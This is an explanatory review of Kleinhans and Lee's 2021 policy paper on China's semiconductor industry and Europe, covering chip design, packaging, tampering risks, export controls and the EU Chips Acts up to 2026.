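# "China's rise in semiconductors and Europe": the 2021 policy paper by Jan-Peter Kleinhans and John Lee

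## What does the paper argue, and what was it answering?

*China's rise in semiconductors and Europe* is a policy paper by Jan-Peter Kleinhans and John Lee on what the growth of China's chip industry means for the European Union. Two Berlin think tanks, the technology policy group Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV, now called interface) and the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), released it jointly on 8 December 2021. The German Foreign Office funded the work but does not necessarily share its views. Kleinhans directed SNV's project on technology and geopolitics, and interface now lists him as a former team member. Lee had worked for Australia's foreign ministry and defence department and then as a senior analyst at MERICS, which he had left by the time the paper came out.

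In 2021, European governments were preparing to spend heavily on chip factories. Kleinhans and Lee argued that factories alone would not deal with Europe's growing dependence on China, and called for investment in chip design, packaging and a permanent effort to track the supply chain. They mention export controls and investment screening only in passing and propose no new European measures of either kind, though some descriptions present the paper as advice on both.

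### From design to finished chip

A chip is a small piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon, that carries electronic circuits. Making one takes three steps. First, engineers design the circuits. A factory called a fab then builds them on silicon discs called wafers, a step known as fabrication or front-end manufacturing. Finally, a plant cuts the wafers into single chips, tests them and encases them for use in products such as phones and cars. This last step is called assembly, test and packaging, or packaging for short. Some firms, such as Intel, both design and fabricate chips. Fabless companies only design them and pay a foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to fabricate them.

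Chip design and fabrication are hard to separate because every design fits one manufacturer's process node. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. To move a chip from TSMC's 5 nm node to Samsung's 5 nm node, engineers would have to redesign most of it. *Mapping China's semiconductor ecosystem in global context* (Lee and Kleinhans, 2021) gives this example. The December paper builds on that longer study, published in June 2021 and called the June report from here on. Because redesign takes so much work, designers commit to a foundry for years, and a new fab in Europe would not automatically attract orders.

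Kleinhans and Lee put design at 50% of the value added in the industry, fabrication at 24% and packaging at 6%. The remaining fifth presumably comes from the inputs, of which the June report lists five: design software, licensed blocks of circuit design, manufacturing equipment, chemicals and blank wafers. Firms in many countries supply these steps and inputs, and Kleinhans and Lee call the whole sequence the value chain. By their figures, a policy aimed only at fabrication ignores the step that adds the most value. Packaging would be the last of the three steps to receive investment if current value added were the only criterion, so the case for investing in it has to rest on something else.

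### Shortages, rivalry and the 20% target

Chips had become a political subject because of a shortage. During the lockdowns of 2020, people bought more computers and used more cloud services, and Chinese firms stockpiled chips for fear of new American export restrictions. Carmakers had cut their orders early in the pandemic, and foundries gave the capacity to other customers. By April 2021, most of the world's major carmakers had halted or reduced production, according to *A new direction for the European Union's half-hearted semiconductor strategy*, a paper by Poitiers and Weil (2021) for the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

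Meanwhile the United States was using its control over parts of the value chain against Chinese companies. TSMC, which relies on some American technology, stopped selling to the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei in 2020. The US also pressed the Netherlands to stop the Dutch equipment maker ASML from selling its most advanced machines to SMIC, China's leading foundry. European firms could lose sales or supplies in this contest without having any say in it. The EU's policy towards China was deliberately mixed, and it officially described the country as a partner, an economic competitor and a systemic rival at once.

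The European answer took the form of a number. In mid-2020 Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, said that Europe should raise its share of world chip production capacity to 20% by 2030, and most member states signed a joint declaration on semiconductors that December. Kleinhans, looking back in a 2024 essay for interface, thought that a story of lost manufacturing glory had suited the mood of a pandemic in which governments were struggling to find masks and hand sanitiser. In Kleinhans's view the story rested on skewed data from the American industry association SIA and the consultancy BCG. (The value-added shares above come from the same two bodies.)

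The meaning of the 20% target has never been quite clear. Breton spoke of production capacity in general. By March 2021, according to Poitiers and Weil, the European Commission was aiming for 20% of the most advanced chips (2 to 5 nm) and described this as a doubling from 10%. But Europe's share of those chips was zero, and the 10% referred to chips of all kinds, mostly older ones.

### China's industrial policy

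China's state programme was by then well under way. In 2014 the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the National Integrated Circuit Industry Development Outline (the 2014 Outline), with targets for design, fabrication, packaging, equipment and materials. It also set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. State bodies put in the first capital and influence where it goes, hoping that private and foreign investors will follow, but most shareholders are state-owned enterprises and other government funds. Lee and Kleinhans suggest that the arrangement may also help China avoid World Trade Organization limits on direct subsidies.

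The first phase of the Big Fund raised RMB 138.7 billion, a little over $20 billion, and closed in 2019. About two thirds of its investments went to fabrication, equipment and materials, a fifth to design and a tenth to packaging. The second phase began in October 2019 with registered capital of RMB 204.15 billion. By mid-2020, fourteen provincial-level governments had their own funds, together worth around RMB 300 billion. Beijing added a third phase in May 2024 with registered capital of RMB 344 billion, slightly more than the first two phases combined.

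Larger totals in circulation need careful reading. Chinese state media said the fund's first phase attracted around RMB 500 billion from other sources, five times its own capital. The RMB 500 billion is five times the fund's initial registered capital of RMB 98.7 billion, but only three and a half times what it eventually raised. Applying the same multiplier to the second phase gives the much-quoted figure of RMB 1 trillion, which Lee and Kleinhans treat as something the Chinese state hopes for, not as guaranteed money.

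The Made in China 2025 programme, launched in 2015, called for domestic production to cover 40% of China's chip consumption by 2020 and 70% by 2025. The estimate for 2020 was only 16%, including foreign-owned plants in China. Even managers of state-linked chip funds doubted that the industry would use state money well and worried that it would crowd out private investors. *Lessons for Europe from China's quest for semiconductor self-reliance* (Bruegel, 2022) lists some of the failures. HSMC, which planned to make 7 and 14 nm chips in Wuhan, received $1.2 billion from a district government and collapsed without making them. Tsinghua Unigroup, one of the main beneficiaries of the Big Fund, defaulted on several bonds.

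Lee and Kleinhans nevertheless judged that the money had probably done more good than harm, since Chinese chip firms had long been short of capital and could count on fast-growing demand. Bruegel was harsher, and warned Europe that subsidies for fabrication do not guarantee success. The spending pattern partly supports this. Chinese firms did best in packaging, which received about a tenth of the money in the Big Fund's first phase, while fabrication received most of it and stayed generations behind. But packaging is also by far the easiest step to enter, and American export controls, which European fabs would not face, held back Chinese fabs. The Chinese record is therefore better evidence that subsidies can be wasted than that European fabs would fail.

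### Nine criteria for one value chain

To decide which dependencies matter, the June report examines each step and input from three sides, with three criteria for each.

| Dimension | Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Revenue capture | Returns that come with a dominant market share |
| | Barriers to entry | How hard it is for a newcomer to establish itself |
| | Spillover benefits | How far strength in this step helps other steps and industries |
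| National security | Espionage risk | Scope for spying or sabotage through this step |
| | Military utility | Importance for military capabilities |
| | Chokepoint | Scope for a dominant country to deny access to others |
| Resilience | Concentrated point of failure | Exposure of the whole chain to one disaster, pandemic or political decision |
| | Spillover damage | Harm to other steps and industries when this one stops |
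| | Replicability | Gains in diversity, and risks of waste, from rebuilding the step elsewhere |

Manufacturing equipment shows why a purely commercial analysis would go wrong. It brings in relatively little revenue compared with design, and newcomers face substantial barriers, so an investor weighing only those two factors would stay away. Lee and Kleinhans predict that China will invest all the same, because equipment is a chokepoint that the United States and its allies dominate, and they can cut Chinese fabs off from it. A government facing that risk may accept a poor return. Success would also bring large spillover benefits, since no fab can run without the machines. Chinese state media reports in 2021 supported the prediction, saying that the second phase of the Big Fund would put more weight on equipment than the first.

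By contrast, China's support for chip design is easy to explain on both commercial and strategic grounds. Revenue is high, barriers to entry are low, and the chips have military uses.

The scheme rates each step on each criterion from low to high but does not weight the criteria, so readers must decide which matter more. Kleinhans and Lee accept this limit. It leaves a gap for policy makers because the criteria conflict. More fabs in China would have eased the chip shortage of 2020 and 2021, which is good for resilience, but they would also have left Europe more dependent on a country it officially regards as a rival.

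### The thesis

The December paper applies this scheme to Europe. Its main claim is that "merely subsidizing semiconductor manufacturing will not suffice" to address the EU's increasing dependence on China. Kleinhans and Lee then name three areas they consider crucial and neglected.

The paper first recommends that Europe support chip design by making funding for start-ups, smaller firms and research spin-offs larger, faster and less bureaucratic, giving them cheaper access to design tools, and backing open standards such as RISC-V, which can be used to design processors without paying royalties. Its second recommendation concerns packaging, where Europe had less than 5% of world capacity. It calls for public money for plants in Europe and partnerships in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Last, it recommends that the EU map the semiconductor value chain continuously, with a standing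 team of experts and in cooperation with the United States and East Asian governments, instead of commissioning a study after each disruption.

Kleinhans and Lee call the focus on front-end subsidies "insufficient", but they do not argue against fabs. They ask that future subsidies also cover packaging, through the same funding schemes. They do not say how large the fab subsidies should be, or what should be cut if the budget cannot cover everything. With a fixed budget, calling for more attention to design and packaging is in effect calling for fewer fabs, and the paper would be stronger if it addressed that trade-off.

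The day before publication, Bloomberg presented the paper's message more sharply than the paper itself does. Its article, *Europe Warned of National Security Risk From China Chip Advances* (2021), led with the danger to security, which is only one of the paper's three dimensions, and reported that Kleinhans and Lee wanted sweeping changes to European plans. Bloomberg also reported that they described fab subsidies as necessary, which slightly overstates what they wrote.

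### The case for fabs and the case against

The European Commission explained its reasoning most fully in retrospect, in the memorandum to *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), its proposal to replace the law that came out of this debate. It argued that the pandemic had exposed weak points in the supply of chips, that other countries were competing for the industry with subsidies, and that Europe would remain structurally vulnerable without large investments in research and manufacturing capacity. It added that uncertain supply is costly even without a crisis, because manufacturers that use chips hold bigger stocks and invest less.

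Poitiers and Weil had argued against this position in July 2021, five months before Kleinhans and Lee, on the grounds that Europe had little demand for the most advanced chips. Those chips go mainly into phones, computers and data centres, and Europe makes few of these. Carmakers matter greatly to the European economy, but the automotive industry accounted for only 8% of semiconductor sales, and the world bought 75 million cars in 2019 compared with 1.5 billion smartphones. A leading-edge fab in Europe would therefore have to find most of its customers outside Europe.

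Poitiers and Weil also objected to the cost. TSMC planned to invest $28 billion in 2021 alone, while the EU had so far allowed €1.7 billion in state aid for microelectronics. A new fab would not help with the existing shortage, since it takes about two years to build and at least four more to break even. They thought Europe could instead benefit from the fabs that American subsidies were attracting to the United States, which would make world supply less dependent on East Asia. They recommended spending on inputs such as equipment, where Europe already had irreplaceable firms, and on research in chip design and software, where a smaller budget can achieve more.

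The weak point in Poitiers and Weil's argument is its reliance on American fabs. They admit that Washington might serve American customers first in a severe shortage, but argue that Europe would be harder to leave out if it controlled indispensable inputs. That leverage could plausibly deter governments from cutting Europe off, but it wouldn't quickly get chips to a carmaker that had run short. The Commission's argument for local production therefore still has some merit for the older chips that European industry uses in quantity, though the objection about customers is hard to answer for leading-edge fabs.

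Bruegel's paper and that of Kleinhans and Lee both favour design and draw on some of the same evidence. Poitiers and Weil use SNV data and cite Kleinhans's earlier work. But they want Europe to support design and inputs instead of joining a subsidy race over fabrication, whereas Kleinhans and Lee want to add other production steps to fabrication as priorities. Bruegel's recommendations barely mention packaging. In design, Poitiers and Weil worried most about dependence on the United States, whose firms dominate both chip design and the software for it, while Kleinhans and Lee were thinking of China.

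### The Chips Act and its revision

The Commission proposed the European Chips Act in February 2022, and the EU adopted it in 2023. The law has three pillars. The first funds research and its transfer to production, including pilot production lines and a shared platform for chip design. The second allows member states to subsidise plants that are the first of their kind in Europe. The third created a European Semiconductor Board to monitor supply and coordinate the response to crises. The law thus covered design and monitoring from the start, but most of the money was for manufacturing plants.

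Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026) notes that the European Chips Act aimed for €43 billion of public investment, of which the Commission controlled €4.5 billion. National governments had to supply the rest, and by Bruegel's count the state aid approved under the Act had reached only €13.75 billion. The American equivalent had awarded $33.7 billion in grants by January 2025. In July 2025, Intel cancelled the intended flagship project, a fab in Magdeburg in eastern Germany. Its chief executive named a lack of customer commitments as a main reason, which is close to what Poitiers and Weil had predicted.

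The Commission's own totals look better because they include private investment. In June 2026 it put commitments to production facilities at over €52 billion. Its November 2026 notice, *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply*, gives over €33 billion for the plants whose state aid the Commission had approved by then. The two figures evidently cover different sets of projects.

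In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, found in its special report *The EU's strategy for microchips* that the EU was very unlikely to reach a 20% share by 2030. The Commission's own forecast had Europe's share rising from 9.8% in 2022 to just 11.7% in 2030. Evertiq repeated this criticism in *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act* (2026), when the revision appeared a year later. The Commission's 2026 proposal again puts Europe's share at under 10%, but according to a footnote this counts the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU, across the whole value chain, which would have excluded Intel's output in Magdeburg.

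The Commission presented Chips Act 2.0 on 3 June 2026. It would repeal the 2023 law but keep its three pillars, and do more to create demand for European chips, for instance through public procurement. The rules on first-of-a-kind plants would expressly cover advanced packaging (placing or stacking several chips in one package), materials, equipment and some design work. The proposal still aims for leading-edge chip production. Its top-priority project is a plant that would combine the newest process nodes with advanced packaging and might begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033. Three weeks before the proposal, Bruegel had called leading-edge production in the EU unrealistic in the near future.

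In October 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, described the 2023 law as too focused on building very large factories and not enough on advanced design, packaging, materials and industrial demand. Kleinhans and Lee had made the same criticism about design and packaging before the first Act existed, but this doesn't prove that they influenced anyone. Bruegel had argued for design even earlier, and by 2026 the loss of the Magdeburg fab and the auditors' report had given EU policymakers other reasons to look beyond fabs.

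Chips Act 2.0 is not yet law. Industry ministers debated it on 24 September 2026 (Council of the EU, *Competitiveness Council*, 2026). On 4 December Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, was still urging the Parliament and the Council to agree on it quickly (European Commission, *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen presents Chips Act 2.0 at high-level roundtable on semiconductors*).

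## Is Europe likely to depend on chips designed in China?

The first argument for supporting European chip design is that a company can enter this step, the most valuable in the chain, without building a factory. When Kleinhans and Lee wrote, Chinese design firms spent about the same share of revenue on research as foreign ones, but most were small and so spent far less money than a large American company such as Nvidia.

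Kleinhans and Lee thought that large Chinese companies from outside the chip industry were changing this. The internet companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had begun designing chips for their own data centres, and makers of phones and home appliances were doing the same for their products. These companies have cash and are their own guaranteed customers. They also know exactly what the chip has to do, so they can design one that is faster or uses less power than a general-purpose chip. Once they have learned to design chips, they can move into other industries that increasingly depend on computing, above all cars. Firms without comparable chips then become less competitive.

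Europe has few companies that specialize in designing chips. It has no large phone or consumer electronics makers to pay for chip design or buy the chips, and its carmakers were slow to invest in chips of their own. Chinese manufacturers have a reason to prefer Chinese designers, because foreign export controls are less likely to interrupt their work.

As evidence, Kleinhans and Lee list ten chips that Chinese firms announced in 2021, including Alibaba's Yitian 710 and Baidu's Kunlun 2 for cloud computing, Cambricon's Siyuan 290 for training AI models, and Horizon Robotics' Journey 5 for self-driving cars. They also cite a trade-press estimate that "maybe 10 or 12 companies" in China could design chips at 5 nm, whereas five years earlier only Huawei had been working at the cutting edge.

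This is good evidence of technical skill but weaker evidence of commercial success. The list records announcements but gives no sales figures, and a firm that can design a 5 nm chip still needs TSMC or Samsung to make it. Kleinhans and Lee say that most Chinese designs were in the middle or lower end of the market. In their June report, they cite an estimate that about 500 Chinese design firms together earned less than 70% of the revenue of the American company Qualcomm in 2019.

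The argument also conflates foreign chip firms losing sales in China with Europe depending on Chinese chips. If Alibaba replaces the foreign processors in its data centres with its own, foreign chip firms lose a customer, but nobody in Europe becomes dependent on Alibaba. Dependence would require European manufacturers to build Chinese chips into their products, or European consumers and public bodies to rely on Chinese products that contain them. The December paper discusses lost sales in China much more than either form of dependence.

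### What the 1% leaves out

The June report puts European firms at around 1% of fabless chip sales in 2020. The December paper gives only the American share, 64%. Both use data from the market research firm IC Insights, which also published shares for the whole market, counting companies by where they are headquartered.

| Headquarters | Share of fabless sales, 2020 | Share of all chip sales, 2020 |
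|---|---|---|
| United States | 64% | 55% |
| South Korea | about 1% | 21% |
| Taiwan | 18% | 7% |
| Europe | about 1% | 6% |
| Japan | about 1% | 6% |
| China | 15% | 5% |

The right-hand column, from IC Insights' *Chinese Companies Hold Only 5% of Global IC Marketshare* (2021), adds companies that run their own fabs. Europe's three big chipmakers, Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics, are among them, so the 1% does leave them out. They design the chips they sell, and Europe was slightly ahead of China with them included. The gap widened in 2021, when Europe stayed at 6% and China fell to 4%, according to Evertiq's *Chinese companies hold Only 4% of global IC marketshare* (2022).

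Fabless companies made about a third of all chip sales in 2020, according to IC Insights figures reported by SemiMedia. China's 15% share of those fabless sales comes to 5% of the whole market, which is practically all Chinese chip sales. By the same arithmetic, European companies had 8 or 9% of sales among firms with their own fabs.

Europe therefore has chip designers, but it lacks designers of advanced processors for phones, data centres and AI. Its established companies are strong in other products, such as power electronics, microcontrollers and sensors. Kleinhans and Lee make an exception for the three chipmakers and the telecoms suppliers Ericsson and Nokia when they call European chip design lacking, but the 1% figure on its own makes Europe's position look much worse than it was. The table also shows that American fabless firms sold four times as much as Chinese ones. A European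 company that needed an advanced processor was far more likely to depend on the United States than on China.

Sales by fabless firms had nevertheless grown by an average of 8% a year between 2010 and 2020, compared with 3% for companies with fabs. A region with almost no fabless firms was therefore missing the faster-growing part of the market, regardless of which other regions were in it.

### Military use and espionage

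The national security argument in the December paper concerns China's armed forces. Better Chinese chips can go into the supercomputers that simulate missile flight, for example, and Alibaba and Baidu work with state-owned conglomerates that supply the military with data analysis and cloud computing. This may well matter for European defence planning, but it isn't a reason to fund European start-ups, because a new chip company in Munich or Grenoble would not weaken the Chinese military. Export controls are the tool for limiting military use, and the paper does not propose any.

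The June report rates the espionage risk in chip design as very limited, because compromising a chip at this stage is complex and expensive. This weakens what would otherwise be a better reason for Europe to want its own designs, the fear of spying and sabotage through Chinese chips. The report adds that design is not an important chokepoint, since many countries can do it and others can rebuild the capability fairly easily with little capital. Training enough engineers is harder and takes years. If low entry barriers helped Chinese firms rise quickly, they should also make it easier for Europeans to respond, and dependence on Chinese designs would be less lasting than dependence on a fab that costs $20 billion. This is less reassuring for a carmaker that has already written its driving software around one supplier's processor.

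Kleinhans and Lee later took the espionage risk more seriously. In *Challenges of a rising Chinese chip design ecosystem* (2023), written for a German Council on Foreign Relations volume on Europe and Chinese technology (DGAP, 2023), they warn that hidden backdoors and "kill switches" become a greater threat as chips grow more complex. Even one Chinese chiplet (a small chip combined with others in a single package) could put an otherwise non-Chinese product at risk.

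The two judgements are compatible because an outsider would find it hard to tamper with another company's design, while a design firm acting on its government's orders would already have access. The risk then depends on who designed the chip and where it is used, and a processor in a power grid deserves more scrutiny than one in a toaster. The chapter gives no example of a Chinese-designed chip with a backdoor, so the danger is plausible but not supported by a documented case.

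### Export controls and the foundries

In 2021 the United States was restricting particular Chinese companies. Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, lost revenue and skilled staff, but other Chinese firms appeared to pick up much of its business, and Kleinhans and Lee saw no damage to Chinese chip design as a whole. TSMC and Samsung still made chips for Chinese customers who were not individually restricted. Kleinhans and Lee wrote that whether American pressure would hold the industry back depended on Washington adopting wider measures.

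In October 2022, the United States introduced rules covering whole categories of technology: supercomputing, AI accelerators for data centres, advanced chip fabrication and the equipment for it. The rules affected chip design indirectly, through the foundries. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, which include TSMC's chips. The new rules also restricted American citizens and green-card holders from working for advanced parts of the Chinese industry, which affected a number of senior people at start-ups.

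Access narrowed further after that. In November 2024, on American orders, TSMC stopped supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made at 7 nm or below, after one of its chips was found in a Huawei AI processor. A US rule of January 2025 required foundries to presume that advanced logic chips at 16 nm or below fall under the controls, with exceptions for smaller chips that an approved company packages. Chinese designers of restricted chips had to turn to Chinese foundries. These were behind TSMC, but SMIC had already made a 7 nm processor for a phone that Huawei released in August 2023.

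The controls cut Chinese AI chip designers off from their best manufacturer, but they also kept many of Nvidia's products out of China, which led customers to look for a domestic supplier. Cambricon reported revenue of RMB 2.88 billion (about $400 million) for the first half of 2025, more than forty times as much as a year earlier. Nvidia was taking in over $40 billion a quarter at the time. Horizon Robotics, which designs processors for cars, reported RMB 1.57 billion for the same six months, an increase of about two thirds. Both companies sell mainly in China, so their growth is better evidence about China's need for foreign chips than about Europe's need for Chinese ones.

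The evidence is less clear outside China. An analysis in the Republic of Agora (2025) found that American designers were ahead in every major segment but were losing global market share to Chinese firms with state support. It cited DeepSeek, a Chinese AI app, as an example of how quickly American leads can disappear, but that is not evidence about chips.

Kleinhans and Lee had expected something like this division. In the DGAP chapter, they thought it highly unlikely that Chinese firms could become more competitive abroad in data-centre AI chips and other high-performance processors if the United States enforced its rules. But the rules did not cover most types of chip, and they expected Chinese designers to keep gaining in chips for cars, phones, industrial equipment and connected household devices. They called it almost certain that European industry would depend more on Chinese-designed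 chips at the end of the decade than in early 2023.

"Almost certain" seems too strong. The same chapter says that Chinese designers mainly work on the restricted processors, and that these account for most of the designers' value to European partners such as carmakers. If so, the controls should slow the dependence it predicts. The chapter also overstates one sign of Chinese progress when it says that Chinese institutions wrote a majority of the papers accepted for a leading chip conference in 2023. They wrote 59 of the 198, or 30%, which was still more than the 42 from the United States.

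The chapter's best European example is Volkswagen, which agreed in October 2022 to take 60% of a $2 billion joint venture with Horizon Robotics. The partners planned a self-driving processor that would be available only in China. Kleinhans and Lee point out that this makes Volkswagen more dependent on doing business there. It does not, however, put Chinese processors into cars on European roads. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation (Chips Act 2.0)* (June 2026) said that European carmakers relied on non-European suppliers for self-driving processors, but did not name China. Cars and connected devices now look like the most plausible route to dependence on Chinese designs. For AI chips in data centres, Europe depends mainly on American firms.

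### Money for start-ups

Kleinhans and Lee wanted start-ups to get money faster. They proposed a section reserved for semiconductors in the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, an EU scheme that gives start-ups grants and buys shares in them. They also asked for simpler access to the large state-aid projects that several EU countries run together, and to EU research partnerships, where small and medium-sized firms had made up less than a quarter of participants. They wanted universities and research institutes to charge their spin-offs less for licences, because high fees put investors off.

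The EU has come close to doing the first of these. Under the 2023 Chips Act, the Accelerator committed its full €300 million for semiconductor and quantum start-ups within two years. The money went to 24 companies, with €62 million in grants and €238 million in recommended share purchases. By May 2026, a second scheme, which works through private investment funds, had led to €116 million of investment in 31 companies.

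These sums are useful for small firms, but China's leading start-ups raise far more. Horizon Robotics alone raised $750 million in two funding rounds less than two years apart, according to the June report, more than twice what the Accelerator divided among 24 companies. In a 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, asked for grants or tax incentives for fabless firms, according to the impact assessment circulated by the Council of the European Union.

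Chips Act 2.0 is much more ambitious. Its annexes describe a €8 to 12 billion project for leading-edge chip design, which the EU, national governments and private investors would fund jointly. Another €3 to 4 billion, part of the plan for a leading-edge fab, could help fabless companies grow. These figures are estimates in a proposal, and nobody has committed the money yet. Brans (2026), in *Chips Act 2.0 Puts Demand at Center of Europe’s Semiconductor Strategy*, noted that the biggest funding questions are left to the negotiations on the next EU budget.

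### Design software and access to fabs

Engineers design chips with specialised software known as electronic design automation. Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor (an American company owned by Germany's Siemens) took about 70% of worldwide revenue from it. Besides raising money, a start-up has to license these tools, and usually also ready-made circuit blocks such as a memory interface, before it has anything to sell.

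It also has to commit to one foundry's process node at the outset and design the chip around that foundry's process design kit, a package of rules and models that describes what the node can make. For these reasons, Kleinhans and Lee wanted public support to cover both design software and access to fabs. European services already offered both at reduced prices, mostly through universities and research institutes.

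The 2023 Chips Act responded with an online design platform for start-ups. It is meant to offer design software, circuit blocks, the process design kits of Europe's publicly funded pilot lines, and help from specialists. The European Parliamentary Research Service counts the platform among the Act's achievements, but the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) calls it "embryonic", which is more accurate. By May 2026 the Commission had chosen the teams to run it and a cloud contractor, but was still negotiating with the main software suppliers. It expected the first full-scale facilities to open by the end of the year, five years after the paper asked for them.

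The platform should lower the cost of a first attempt at designing a chip, but European designers will still depend on American software. Pilot lines are built to test technology, so a company that succeeds on one may have to redesign its chip for a commercial foundry. The Commission hopes to add design kits from commercial fabs to the platform, if their owners agree.

### RISC-V

The last design remedy concerns the instruction set, the basic commands that a processor can execute. Software written for one instruction set does not automatically run on another, which makes it hard for customers to switch. Arm, a British company, licenses the one that almost all smartphones use. Intel and AMD control x86, long the standard for PCs and servers. The RISC-V instruction set is royalty-free, but a company that uses it still has to design or license the processor itself, and in 2021 far fewer ready-made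 circuit blocks were available for RISC-V than for Arm.

Kleinhans and Lee saw an opening for Europe partly because Nvidia was trying to buy Arm, and other chip firms feared that a competitor would own technology they depended on. The takeover collapsed in February 2022, two months after the paper appeared, because competition authorities opposed it. That removed the most urgent reason for leaving Arm, but RISC-V was still attractive for its cost and the freedom to adapt it.

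China had seen the same opportunity earlier. Shanghai began subsidising RISC-V chips in 2018, and in 2020 Alibaba released what it called the most powerful RISC-V processor in the world. The association that oversees RISC-V moved from the United States to Switzerland to avoid American export controls, and by 2021 more than half of its board members had links to Chinese companies or research institutions.

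RISC-V is an odd tool for reducing dependence on China, because the standard is open and Chinese firms can benefit from European improvements to it, just as European firms can from Chinese ones. It mainly protects Europe against dependence on Arm, or against an American government that might one day restrict access to American processor designs. Kleinhans and Lee wanted Europe to become a front-runner in RISC-V, with research money and industry alliances for particular uses such as cars. Chips Act 2.0 takes up that idea with a project to develop a RISC-V processor for self-driving vehicles, up to a design that a fab has turned into silicon. The European Commission has not said how much the project will cost.

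### Finding customers

All three remedies help companies supply chips, but the main problem described in the paper is that Europe lacks companies to buy them. A start-up with cheap software and a public grant would still lack a customer like Alibaba to place the first order. Kleinhans and Lee addressed this better in their 2023 DGAP chapter. Their first recommendation there is that European carmakers, telecoms companies, manufacturers and health-care firms plan future chips together and treat them as a way to beat competitors, which would give them a reason to pay for design teams or hire European ones. The industry alliance meant to host such talks had still not started work more than 18 months after the planned date.

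The chapter also recommends protecting companies that the rest of the world cannot replace. Its main example is ASML, whose machines every fab needs to go beyond 7 nm. This is a more modest aim than matching Chinese chip design, because Europe would accept using some Chinese chips and try to make sure that China needs something in return. But ASML's position does little for a European carmaker choosing a processor, and the Commission's project for self-driving cars will succeed only if carmakers buy the result.

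## Why does the paper see a security risk in where chips are packaged?

A packaging plant cuts up the wafer, connects each chip to metal contacts, and encases and tests the chips. Its machines cost less than a fab's and its chemicals need not be as pure, but the work takes a lot of labour and earns thin margins. Chipmakers therefore moved most of it to their own plants or contract firms in Asia, where wages were lower.

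Lee and Kleinhans put China's share of the world packaging industry at 5% in 2012 and 20% in 2019, and say foreign acquisitions drove much of the growth. In 2015 the Big Fund helped the Chinese firm JCET pay $780 million for a Singaporean company, then the world's fourth-largest packaging firm. A year later the fund supported a joint venture between another Chinese firm, Tongfu, and subsidiaries of the American chip designer AMD, which gave Tongfu access to more advanced technology. Taiwan blocked Tsinghua Unigroup from buying three Taiwanese packaging firms, and Lee and Kleinhans doubt that growth through acquisitions can continue.

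According to Kleinhans and Lee, Taiwan and China together had more than 60% of the world's packaging capacity, including plants that Western companies own there. Europe had less than 5% in 2019. The 60% figure combines two places that pose different risks. A war across the Taiwan Strait could stop work in both at once, but only the plants in China give Beijing direct control over European supplies. The December paper doesn't give China's share of the 60%, and the June report says only that China has more than 20% of the world's packaging plants.

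Dependence on these plants could hurt Europe in three ways. Someone could tamper with chips there, a government could stop the finished chips from leaving, or European companies could fall behind as packaging becomes more important to a chip's performance. The packaging chapter of the December paper treats tampering as the threat to national security and falling behind as the threat to competitiveness. It contains little about a government withholding chips, as happened to European carmakers in 2025.

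### Tampering

Kleinhans and Lee argue that an attacker needs less skill, money and time to compromise a chip in a packaging plant than during design or fabrication. The attacker might add a backdoor or a switch that disables the chip. Software attacks are cheaper still, but a hardware backdoor is more persistent and much harder to detect. If this is right, a new European fab does not remove the danger as long as it sends its wafers to China for packaging.

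The evidence that packaging is the weakest point is thin. The December paper supports the claim with a single conference talk from 2019. Perez and Pagliarini (2020), in *A Survey on Split Manufacturing*, write that attackers typically insert malicious circuitry during fabrication, because the foundry has the complete layout and can easily find the critical places. They add that packaging and test plants may be untrustworthy too. *Analysis of Hardware Manipulations in Distributed Manufacturing Processes*, a study from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), describes tampering as possible at almost every stage of development and production. The study's experiments used programmable chips and circuit boards, and its project leader said that hidden changes were incredibly difficult to find, according to idw's *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024).

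Both views could be correct, since tampering at a foundry may be more powerful, while tampering at a packaging plant may take fewer resources. If so, moving packaging to Europe would block only one of several ways to tamper with chips.

The December paper also mentions two Bloomberg reports, from 2018 and 2021, about server circuit boards made in China. According to Bloomberg, someone had added a chip to the boards that sent data to China from the networks of American companies and government agencies. Kleinhans and Lee acknowledge that the companies denied this and that many experts criticised the reports. Even if the reports were accurate, the tampering they describe would have happened after packaging, when factories mount chips on circuit boards. A chip packaged in Dresden could still end up on a compromised board in Shenzhen. The paper offers no documented case of tampering during packaging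 itself.

The risk also depends heavily on the chip. A processor in a military radio or a government server is an attractive target, but a diode, which only lets current flow in one direction, is of little use to a spy. The risk of tampering is therefore a reason to have trusted plants for a limited number of sensitive chips, but a weak reason to move the packaging of ordinary car parts.

### Split manufacturing

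Kleinhans and Lee describe split manufacturing as a strategy in which untrusted foundries make the wafers and trusted plants package them. The survey they cite, by Perez and Pagliarini, instead describes two foundries sharing the fabrication of the same wafer. An advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted foundry, which can be less advanced, adds the rest of the wiring on top. The untrusted foundry never sees all the connections, so it has trouble working out what the circuit does and where to alter it.

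The confusion probably comes from two similar terms. Engineers call the upper layers of wiring, which are part of wafer fabrication, the "back end of line", while "back-end manufacturing" means packaging.

Even if the packaging plant is trusted, the foundry still receives the whole design, so a trusted plant only protects a chip from tampering during packaging, not before it. Even the technique in the survey has uncertain benefits. Design software tends to place connected parts of a circuit close together, so an attacker can guess many of the missing connections. Some of the studies that Perez and Pagliarini reviewed report almost perfect reconstruction, while others report very little success. The technique also requires two foundries that have compatible technologies and are willing to work together, and in 2020 it was not part of the normal supply chain.

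A German research project has since used the term in a sense closer to the December paper's. Between 2022 and 2025, research institutes and companies including Bosch and Audi worked on electronics whose parts come from different manufacturers, some outside Europe, and are joined at a trusted site in Germany. Fraunhofer IZM, one of the institutes, says that no supplier can infer the whole system from the part it makes. Trusted packaging does offer some protection against foundries here, because the designers have divided the system among several chips.

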